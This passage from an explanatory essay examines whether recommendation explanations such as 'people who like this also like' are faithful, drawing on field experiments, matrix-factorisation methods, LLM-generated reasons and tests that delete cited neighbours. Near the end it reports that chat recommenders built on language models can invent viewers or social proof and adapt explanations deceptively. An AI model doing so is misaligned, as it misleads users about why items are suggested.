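In the second, 360 people each picked three of nine books to look at, and the pattern was similar. But the researchers left out 133 participants who couldn't recall which sentence they had seen, and the pattern was not statistically significant with everyone included, so the evidence that attractiveness matters is weak. More than a third of the participants couldn't remember the reason for a suggestion they had just judged. In the painting experiment, where the sentence was on the button itself, 94 per cent could remember it.

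There is better evidence that the statement backfires when the other people are visibly unlike the reader. In the second of these experiments, all the participants were at least 25, and one group saw the user-based sentence with a chart showing that the customers were aged 18 to 24. That group's willingness to click was 0.89 points lower than with the item-based sentence, and the result held when everyone was included.

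The experiment with forthcoming books used gender instead. When 95 to 100 per cent of the people who liked a book were of the other gender, the click rate for the book suggested alongside it was 6.55 percentage points lower with the user-based statement than with the item-based one, a relative drop of 19 per cent from about 35 per cent. Gender doesn't explain the whole drop, since the user-based statement also got slightly fewer clicks when the readers were of the participant's own gender. Comparing the own-gender and other-gender cues directly gives a difference of 3.8 points, but this probably understates the effect because both averages include books that men and women liked equally.

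People might avoid such suggestions because they expect to dislike the book. Gai and Klesse say experienced users may also want to keep the system from drawing the wrong conclusion about them. A man who clicks on a book that mostly women like may expect the system to recommend more such books. Gai and Klesse also suspect that naming friends could backfire, since people know how their friends' tastes differ from their own. One participant in the music experiment ruled out an artist for that reason.

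### Later tests of the wording

*The Effect of Recommendation Framing on the Outcomes of Recommendation Agents* (Deng and Chau, 2021) added a plain label, "Recommended product", to the comparison. In its preliminary results, user-based and item-based statements both attracted more clicks than the plain label, but neither attracted more than the other. People considered the system more useful with the user-based statement, though. Giving a reason may matter more than which reason is given. The two bare sentences on MovieLens were also nearly tied.

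A tie doesn't necessarily contradict the WeChat results, because only a very large test can detect such small differences. If the true rates are 0.51 and 0.72 per cent, a test needs about 22,000 readers per sentence to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. For rates of 1.06 and 1.25 per cent, it needs about 50,000.

*Effectiveness of product recommendation framing on online retail platforms* (Zhang, Balaji and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which people were more willing to click on products labelled "customers who viewed this also viewed" than on those presented as a comparison of similar items. The researchers attribute this to people seeing the recommendations as more valuable. The difference appeared only when there were few recommendations and when the products were close substitutes for the one on the page.

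The WeChat test met the first condition because readers saw only two links. Many shop pages meet neither condition. For example, a telescope's page may show a long row of other products, including a star atlas, which nobody buys in place of a telescope. Zhang and colleagues also measured what people said they would click on, not their actual clicks.

Tests of explanations in general suggest that the effect on a whole service is small. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on the Dutch news platform Blendle, in which adding explanations didn't make users open significantly more articles. The researchers who ran it thought the explanations might not have been prominent enough, which is plausible given how many people in the book experiment forgot the sentence they had seen.

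*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test with tens of millions of members of a streaming service. Compared with no explanations, showing explanations led to relative increases of 0.2 per cent in viewing of titles new to the member and 0.3 per cent in sessions where the member found something to play. These explanations were not specifically about other people's choices, and plays are a different measure from clicks. Still, a 41 per cent increase in clicks on a link that hardly anyone uses can make almost no difference to how much people read or watch in total.

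### A sentence with no readers behind it

The sentence on WeChat had no calculation behind it, unlike "customers who bought this also bought" on the telescope page, which left out part of one. The researchers selected the old articles by hand, then randomly assigned each one a sentence, another article to appear with, and a day. Gai and Klesse write that they had no access to individual users' data, so they couldn't check whether people who liked one article also liked another. Neither the paper nor the appendix in Gai's thesis, which contains the survey questions, the full regression results and the pilot studies, reports any reader data to support the sentence.

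When the first subscribers saw "People who like this article also like", the line could not have been based on what readers liked, because the headline article was new that day and nobody had read it yet. The researchers had also deliberately suggested some of the company's least-read articles. A subscriber who took the line literally would have expected articles that other readers had enjoyed.

Random assignment is a strength of the experiment because a real recommender system might have paired one sentence with better articles, making it impossible to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the articles. But it also means that the test measured the effect of a claim that had no basis in how the articles were chosen.

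The claim could still have been true by luck. Jijitang's subscribers have similar interests, so some people who liked a headline article probably would have liked the old one too. That would be true of almost any two articles on the account. The claim could also have become partly true because every click would add to the records of people who read both articles, the same kind of loop as on Amazon's product pages.

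The item-based sentences had more support. "More analyses of scientific research" was true, because the articles were analyses of scientific research. "Similar to this article" was loosely true, since the articles covered the same broad subject, though nobody had compared them. In the first field test, an unsupported statement therefore attracted more clicks than a true one.

The painting experiment is an even clearer example. The researchers had paired paintings by theme, such as seascapes, so "Similar painting to this" gave the real reason for the suggestion. "People who like this painting also like" did slightly better, even though it did not give the real reason. In the last book experiment, the researchers told participants that the suggestions came from readers on Amazon, although none of the books was on sale yet.

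Click-through rates are therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful. On MovieLens, an invented accuracy figure persuaded people in an imaginary situation, and the WeChat tests suggest that an unsupported explanation can also work on a real service. A company that chose its labels by counting clicks could choose a false one, and its users would have no way to notice.

Nobody asked the WeChat readers what they thought of the articles, so the tests provide no evidence about effectiveness. Subscribers who clicked on "People who like this article also like" and repeatedly found something dull might in time learn to ignore the explanation, but each test lasted less than two months, and the account had not recommended articles before the first one.

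Gai suggests using the wording to draw people towards unpopular or unfamiliar products, which recommender systems tend to neglect. This could help people discover more, but a system has the least data on who likes a product when few people have tried it. The user-based statement would therefore have the least support for the products Gai proposes using it on.

### Whether a hybrid system makes both statements true

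Gai and Klesse (2019), in *The Science Behind "Recommended for You"*, argue that companies can describe the same recommendation either way, because many systems combine data about users with data about items. Data scientists they interviewed at a large European online shop disagreed about which kind of data best described their own system. Either wording could therefore be a fair but partial summary of the process.

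That defence works only if the data named in the label favoured the item. Suppose a news site gives each article a score from readers' behaviour, R, and a score from its content, C, and combines them as

score = w × R + (1 − w) × C

where w is the weight of the readers' behaviour. Ana has just finished an article, and the site is choosing between two others:

| Article | R | C | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.7 |
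|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

With a weight of 0.2 on readers' behaviour, the site suggests article X. That behaviour is part of the calculation, but it favoured Y, so "People who like this also like" would give Ana the wrong reason for seeing X. With a weight of 0.7, the site suggests Y, and "Similar to this article" would be misleading. A company could check for this by recalculating the ranking without one kind of data. If X still comes first without the data on readers' behaviour, that behaviour is not why Ana is seeing it.

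Gai and Klesse also give Amazon's item-to-item method as an example of a hybrid, but that method uses no information about the products themselves. Shoppers who read "Similar to this item" would probably think of features such as the subject or the brand, so that statement describes the method less accurately than "People who like this also like" does.

The paper advises managers to consider the user-based statement for customers with little experience and for products that people already like. If the other customers differ from the reader in some obvious way, it also suggests hiding that fact, emphasising customers who are more similar, or switching to the item-based statement. A shop that did this would choose each explanation for its effect on the reader. Two people could be shown the same book for the same reason but get different explanations, and Ana might not learn that nearly everyone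 who liked it was a teenager, which could have helped her decide.

The hybrid argument also can't justify the sentence on WeChat, because no recommender system, hybrid or otherwise, had chosen the articles.

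## Neighbour explanations for systems that consult no neighbours

Many real recommender systems are a harder case than the randomly assigned articles on WeChat. They learn from other people's ratings but never look for people like the user. A site can still show "people like you liked this" beside the result. Naveed, Loepp and Ziegler (2020), in *On the Use of Feature-based Collaborative Explanations*, note that explanations like Amazon's "also bought" stay simple however complex the method behind them.

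### Two numbers for Ana and two for film D

Matrix factorisation gives each user and each film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose Ana's numbers are (1.2, 0.5) and film D's are (3.0, 1.0). The prediction is

1.2 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 4.1

Real systems use longer lists of numbers, and nobody decides what each number means. One number might turn out to correspond to a taste for serious drama, but most have no meaning that a site could put into words for Ana.

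The system finds the numbers by going through the known ratings repeatedly. It predicts each rating, measures the error, and adjusts the user's and the film's numbers slightly to reduce it. Suppose Ben's numbers are (1.0, 1.0), so the system predicts he will give film D a 4, but he gave it a 5. With a much larger step than real systems use, the film's numbers might move to (3.1, 1.1). Its prediction for Ana then rises to 4.27, although the system has not compared her with Ben.

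One such adjustment to the film's numbers changes Ana's prediction by

2α × e × (p(a) · p(u))

where α is the step size, e is how far the other person's rating was above the prediction, and p(a) · p(u) is the product of Ana's numbers and that person's. For Ben this is 2 × 0.05 × 1 × 1.7 = 0.17. The product is large when two people's numbers point the same way, so people with similar taste do pull Ana's prediction towards their own opinion.

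But almost everyone else who rated film D also affects Ana's prediction slightly. If someone's numbers point the opposite way to Ana's, her prediction goes up when that person likes the film less than expected, much as Dev's dislike counted in the film's favour in the original GroupLens. Even people who have never seen film D affect the prediction, because their ratings shape the numbers for films Ana has rated, which in turn shape hers. After training, the system could delete every rating and still predict 4.1, since it needs only the four numbers.

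"People like you liked it" is true as a statement about other people if the users with ratings most like Ana's did like film D, which anyone with the data can check. It is false as a description of the procedure, because no step looks for similar users. Whether it gives the cause is harder to settle. Similar people's ratings probably helped to raise the prediction, but so did many other people's, and the four numbers don't show how much each person contributed.

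The statement can also be wrong about what similar users chose. Suppose Ana likes both westerns and musicals, which few others do. The system can learn which musicals she would enjoy from people who love musicals and hate westerns. The ten users most like her overall may never have seen the musical it suggests. Abdollahi and Nasraoui (2016), in *Explainable Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, point out that matrix factorisation doesn't guarantee that a user's nearest neighbours liked the suggested item, so a site may have no neighbours to cite.

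### Training the system to agree with the neighbours

Abdollahi and Nasraoui's solution is to change the training so that the system favours films the neighbours have rated. They first find each user's k nearest neighbours from their ratings. The support for film i among Ana's neighbours is

W(a,i) = (number of her k neighbours who rated film i) / k

if this is above a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

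J = Σ [ (r(a,i) − p(a) · q(i))² + (β/2)(‖p(a)‖² + ‖q(i)‖²) + (λ/2) ‖p(a) − q(i)‖² W(a,i) ]

The sum runs over all known ratings r(a,i), with p(a) for the user's numbers and q(i) for the film's. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second keeps the numbers small, which stops the system from fitting the known ratings too closely. These two terms are standard, but the third is new. It penalises the distance between a user's numbers and those of a film that her neighbours have rated, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

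Suppose Ana gave film A a 5, eight of her ten neighbours rated it, and its numbers are currently (3.0, 1.0), the same as film D's. The prediction is 4.1, so the squared error is 0.81. The squared distance between Ana's numbers and the film's is 1.8² + 0.5² = 3.49. With λ at 0.1, a value the researchers used, the new term adds 0.05 × 3.49 × 0.8, or about 0.14.

Training can reduce that penalty by moving Ana's numbers and the film's towards each other. If each list moves a tenth of the way, they become (1.38, 0.55) and (2.82, 0.95), and the prediction rises to 4.4. Moving the two lists together by equal amounts always raises their product until they meet, so the new term favours films with neighbour support. The term acts directly only on films Ana has already rated, so Film D benefits only if its numbers resemble those of films that gained from it.

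The researchers tested this on the MovieLens data with 100,000 ratings. They counted a suggestion as explainable if at least one neighbour had rated the film. When they gave the new term more weight, more suggestions became explainable. They report that two measures of accuracy, one for predicted ratings and one for the ranking of films, "remain almost unchanged".

However, the test of what counts as explainable is easy to pass. If a third of all users have rated a film, and Ana's ten neighbours are no more likely than other users to have done so, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them has. The formula for W also counts neighbours who rated the film whether or not they liked it. A film that all ten of them hated would get full support, and the explanation "people like you liked it" would be false.

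A later version fixes the second problem by using neighbours' expected rating. In *Using Explainability for Constrained Matrix Factorization*, Abdollahi and Nasraoui offer the explanation that 8 out of 10 people with similar interests gave the film at least 6 points out of 10. This specifies how many people there are and how much they liked the film, which "people like you loved D" does not. They again report no significant loss of accuracy.

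With this kind of training, the neighbours' ratings at least influence the choice by design. But film D might have come first even without the extra term, and there would be no way to tell from Ana's four numbers.

### Borrowing a reason from a simpler method

Another option is to leave the complex system unchanged and look for a reason afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. In *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020) run six simple recommenders beside the complex one. If a simple recommender also gives the suggested film a high enough score, the site can show that recommender's reason.

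One of the six finds neighbours by comparing the sets of films people like. If Ana likes five films and Ben likes seven, with three in common, their similarity is 3 divided by the 9 films that at least one of them likes, or 0.33. When enough of Ana's neighbours like film D, the site can show her the explanation that it recommended the film because a certain percentage of the users who share her favourites also like it.

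The researchers tried this with 207 people, mostly engineering students, each of whom named five films they liked. Two systems made the suggestions. One used matrix factorisation, and the other was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a person's list of films into a few numbers and rebuilds a longer list from them. This table shows how often four of the reasons fitted a suggestion, and how people rated the explanations from 1 to 5:

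| Reason | Fitted matrix factorisation | Fitted autoencoder | Rating of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who like one of your films also like this | 34% | 70% | 3.83 |
| Shares actors, genre or director with a film you like | 29% | 59% | 3.74 |
| Similar users like this | 15% | 40% | 3.59 |
| This film is popular | 23% | 35% | 3.26 |
| "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you" | – | – | 3.66 |

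The neighbour reason fitted only about one in seven of the suggestions from matrix factorisation. Five films give little information for finding neighbours, and the researchers set the thresholds by hand, so another site could get quite different figures. Participants rated the neighbour explanation about the same as the last sentence in the table, which gives no reason.

Shmaryahu and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the share of suggestions that a reason fits. This doesn't measure whether the reason is faithful to how the system made the suggestion, and a site could raise it to 100 per cent just by lowering the thresholds. They acknowledge that the explanations don't reflect the computation behind the suggestion. The percentage of similar users who like film D may be accurate, but the word "because" falsely presents it as the cause of the suggestion. Without that word, "80 per cent of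 people who like the same films as you also like this one" would be true.

Agreement between the methods may still be useful to Ana. When the neighbour reason fitted a film but participants didn't see it, they rated the film 4.62 on average, compared with 3.55 for films that no reason fitted. Those who saw the neighbour reason rated the film 4.04 on average, based on only 26 ratings. So the films that the neighbour reason fitted seem to have been better suggestions, and there is no sign that showing the reason made people like them more.

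Participants said an explanation should be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only property they considered unimportant was whether it fully explained the mechanism. They may not have noticed that these preferences can conflict, since an explanation that gives the wrong cause isn't accurate. Many also showed little interest in any explanation. When the reason was behind a button, they opened it for 24 per cent of films.

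### A language model in between

Language models can turn a recommender's numbers into sentences, so several research groups now use them to write the reasons for recommendations. *From latent factors to language* started from an interpretable form of matrix factorisation. It describes five imaginary types of viewer, gives each type a rating from 1 to 5 for every film, and treats each real user as a mixture of types. If Ana is 60 per cent a type that gives film D a 5 and 40 per cent a type that gives it a 3.5, her predicted rating for the film is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.4.

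A site could truthfully tell Ana that she resembles a type of viewer who loves this film. The system learned these types from the ratings of 135,616 users and uses them directly in the calculation, though they are not real people. This is about as close as matrix factorisation comes to "people like you liked it".

The study's explanations omitted this. A language model first named and described each type from its film ratings, with names such as "The Epic Enthusiast", and then wrote reasons for individual suggestions. Its instructions were to "spark curiosity" and not to mention the weights of the types. One explanation recommended *Jurassic Park* for its "mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition". The recommender had no data on epic action or human ambition. The language model had inferred such themes from titles and genres, so even the explanations that the researchers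 consider faithful omit the other viewers and attribute the suggestion to the film's content.

The 326 participants were in four groups. One saw no explanation. The others saw a reason from the model's viewer types, a reason from films they had rated highly, or a combination. Opinions of the suggested films did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .64). These are the significant differences between the three kinds of explanation:

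| Statement | Rated higher | Rated lower | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand why this film was recommended | Rated films | Viewer types | .037 |
| I understand broadly how the system works | Rated films | Viewer types | .044 |
| I can make an informed decision | Viewer types | Combination | .008 |
| I can make an informed decision | Rated films | Combination | .004 |
| It helps me tell whether I would like the film | Rated films | Combination | .006 |
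| I am satisfied with the explanation | Viewer types | Combination | < .001 |
| I am satisfied with the explanation | Rated films | Combination | .018 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to faithfulness. People felt they understood the system better after reading a reason that did not describe how it worked. The evidence is thin, because both p-values are close to .05 and each person judged three films, which makes the answers less independent than the tests may have assumed. All the differences were small, and the typical answer in every group was 4 out of 5. But nothing suggests people recognised which reason came from the recommender's own calculation. Some complained that this reason could apply to any film or user.

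References to films a person has seen can also be more persuasive. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, 759 people rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to watch a suggested film. The average was 4.85 when the text linked the film to ones they had seen, 4.61 with no explanation, and 4.36 when the text praised only the film itself. The system had data on which films people had watched but not on whether they had enjoyed them, and the researchers warn that language models tend to treat watching as liking.

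### Giving the language model other people's choices

XRec, which Ma, Ren and Huang introduced in 2024, gives the language model data about other users more directly. It begins with a collaborative filtering method that treats users and items as points in a network and links each user to the items they chose. The method learns a list of numbers for each point, partly from the points linked to it, so people who chose the same things as Ana have some influence on her list.

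A language model can't use these lists directly, because it represents words with a different kind of numbers. XRec adds an adapter, a set of small networks that convert Ana's list and the item's list into the language model's format. The language model then uses the converted lists and ordinary text to write a paragraph about why Ana would like the item. Its input doesn't include the names or number of similar users, so a statement that "many people with your taste" had chosen the item would not be based on a count.

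The training is a bigger problem for faithfulness. Systems like XRec learn to write explanations by imitating text derived from users' reviews, so they learn to predict what Ana might praise after using the product. That can be quite different from why the recommender picked it. *FIRE* (2025) makes this criticism of review-based explanations in general, and finds that they often contain generic praise or irrelevant details that don't reflect the recommender's decision.

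The explanations don't match the reviews very well either. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six such systems on five categories of Amazon products. Kabongo and Guigue split each explanation into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and had a language model score how well the user's review supported them. Average support ranged from 4 to 33 per cent, with XRec highest in four of the five categories. The same systems scored 0.81 to 0.90 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, so the explanations sounded right while making unsupported claims.

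These figures probably overstate how often the explanations were wrong. A reviewer who praises a jumper's design may not mention that it fits well, and the test would then count a true statement about the fit as unsupported. The test also compares the explanation with the user's opinion, not with how the recommender chose the item, so a perfect score would not show that an explanation is faithful.

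An explanation can also be true of the item but give the user a poor reason to choose it. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) distinguishes this error from a false claim about the item. If film D is a musical and Ana dislikes musicals, an explanation that calls it a thriller would be false, while one that recommends it to her for its songs would be accurate about the film but wrong about her taste.

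### Invented reasons that people prefer

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared true reasons with invented ones. Their recommender finds films by following links, such as from a film the user has watched to its genre, then to another film in that genre, and this path is the real reason for the suggestion. A language model wrote explanations from the path, from the user's viewing history, or from neither. When it had no information about the user, it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

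In all, 216 people rated the explanations on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness, from 1 to 5:

| What the language model received, besides the film's title | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No facts about the user's taste or the system, but a request for transparency for a lay reader | 3.63 |
| Viewing history, with a request for transparency for a lay reader | 3.57 |
| Viewing history, with a note that the reader was a lay person | 3.49 |
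| Viewing history | 3.49 |
| The real path | 3.12 |

People gave the highest ratings to explanations that could be true only by luck, and the lowest to those based on the real reason. Length may account for much of this. The explanations from the path were usually a single sentence of about 28 words, and ratings tended to rise with length (a correlation of 0.46). The first four averages are also close together. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer invented reasons as such, but they clearly didn't rate them lower. Wardatzky and colleagues advise companies to check explanations for accuracy separately, because neither people nor language models reliably notice false content.

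The explanations in that study invented facts about the user. A chat assistant could also invent facts about other users, telling Ana that "people with your taste loved this film" without any record of who else liked it. No study appears to have directly measured how often assistants do this. Language models learn from public text, including reviews, so "many viewers loved this" may have some basis, but "people with your taste" requires data linking other people's choices to Ana's, which an assistant without access to a recommender's records wouldn't have.

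*Beyond Persuasion* (2024) found that chat recommenders built on language models can mislead users with deceptive explanations, because they adapt to what the user has said instead of describing the item accurately. If Ana mentions that she trusts other viewers more than critics, such an assistant might well invent viewers who liked the film it suggests. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) gives a simulated chat recommender a choice of six persuasion strategies, including social proof, which involves citing other users' high ratings. That strategy is honest only if the system has such ratings.

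### Deleting the neighbours

A tester can check whether a neighbour explanation is faithful by deleting the people it cites. If a site tells Ana that eight of her ten nearest neighbours liked film D, the tester can remove those eight from the data, retrain the system, and see whether it still suggests the film. In the first example, Ana's only neighbours were Ben and Carla. Without them the system can't make a prediction, so their ratings were necessary.

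A suggestion based on many people's ratings can survive the test even if the explanation is right. Suppose a system scores a film by its average rating among people similar to Ana. If 1,000 such people rated film D at 4.5 on average, deleting ten who gave it a 5 lowers the average only to 4.495. The film stays at the top of her page, although it was suggested entirely because of similar people's ratings. If only 12 similar people had rated it, with the same average, deleting those ten would leave two ratings with an average of 2. A tester should therefore remove similar users in growing numbers and record when the film drops out.

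A film can also drop out for reasons unrelated to similar taste. Matrix factorisation usually starts from random numbers, so two training runs on the same data can produce different lists. Deleting any ten people who loved film D would also weaken it a little, whether or not they resembled Ana. The tester needs two comparisons to rule these out, as in this invented result from 20 training runs of each kind:

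| Deleted before training | Runs that still suggest film D |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 of 20 |
| Ten cited neighbours | 8 of 20 |
| Ten other people who gave film D the same ratings | 18 of 20 |

Here the cited neighbours mattered much more than other fans of the film, which supports "people like you liked it" as a reason. If the last row had also been 8, the film would have needed ten fans, whether or not they were like Ana, and "popular with other viewers" would have been the better explanation.

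Deleting the neighbours entirely also removes their ratings of other films, which changes the numbers for every film they rated. Film D might then disappear because a rival film moved up. Deleting only the neighbours' ratings of film D tests more narrowly whether their liking for it mattered, but leaves in place their indirect influence through other films. A careful tester would probably run both tests.

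Retraining a large system for every explanation would take far too much computation, so a company or an auditor would have to test a sample of explanations or estimate the effect. *Exploring explanations for matrix factorization recommender systems* (Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi, 2017) proposes a way to measure the contribution of earlier input to a prediction. Shmaryahu and colleagues note that statistical methods for estimating such influence often need heavy computation too.

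Recent research applies the same idea to the user's own history, which is easier because the system can make a new list from a shortened history without retraining. In an example from *Why This, Not That?* (2026), a system ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart* for an invented user. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's profile reverses the order. Removing other science fiction films the user liked would matter much less, so "because you like science fiction" would be too broad an explanation.

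*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) finds items in the user's history whose removal would push the top suggestion off the list, then has a language model write an explanation from those items and a sample of the rest. The language model could still add false details, but it starts from items that did affect the suggestion. A site could do the same with neighbours by testing which people's ratings a suggestion depends on before mentioning those people.

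*Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (2026) points out that users can also act on explanations drawn from their own history, if the site lets them edit their profile. If Ana learns that she is seeing *Alien* because she liked *Halloween*, she can remove *Halloween* and see what changes, which she couldn't do if the explanation cited another user, such as Ben.
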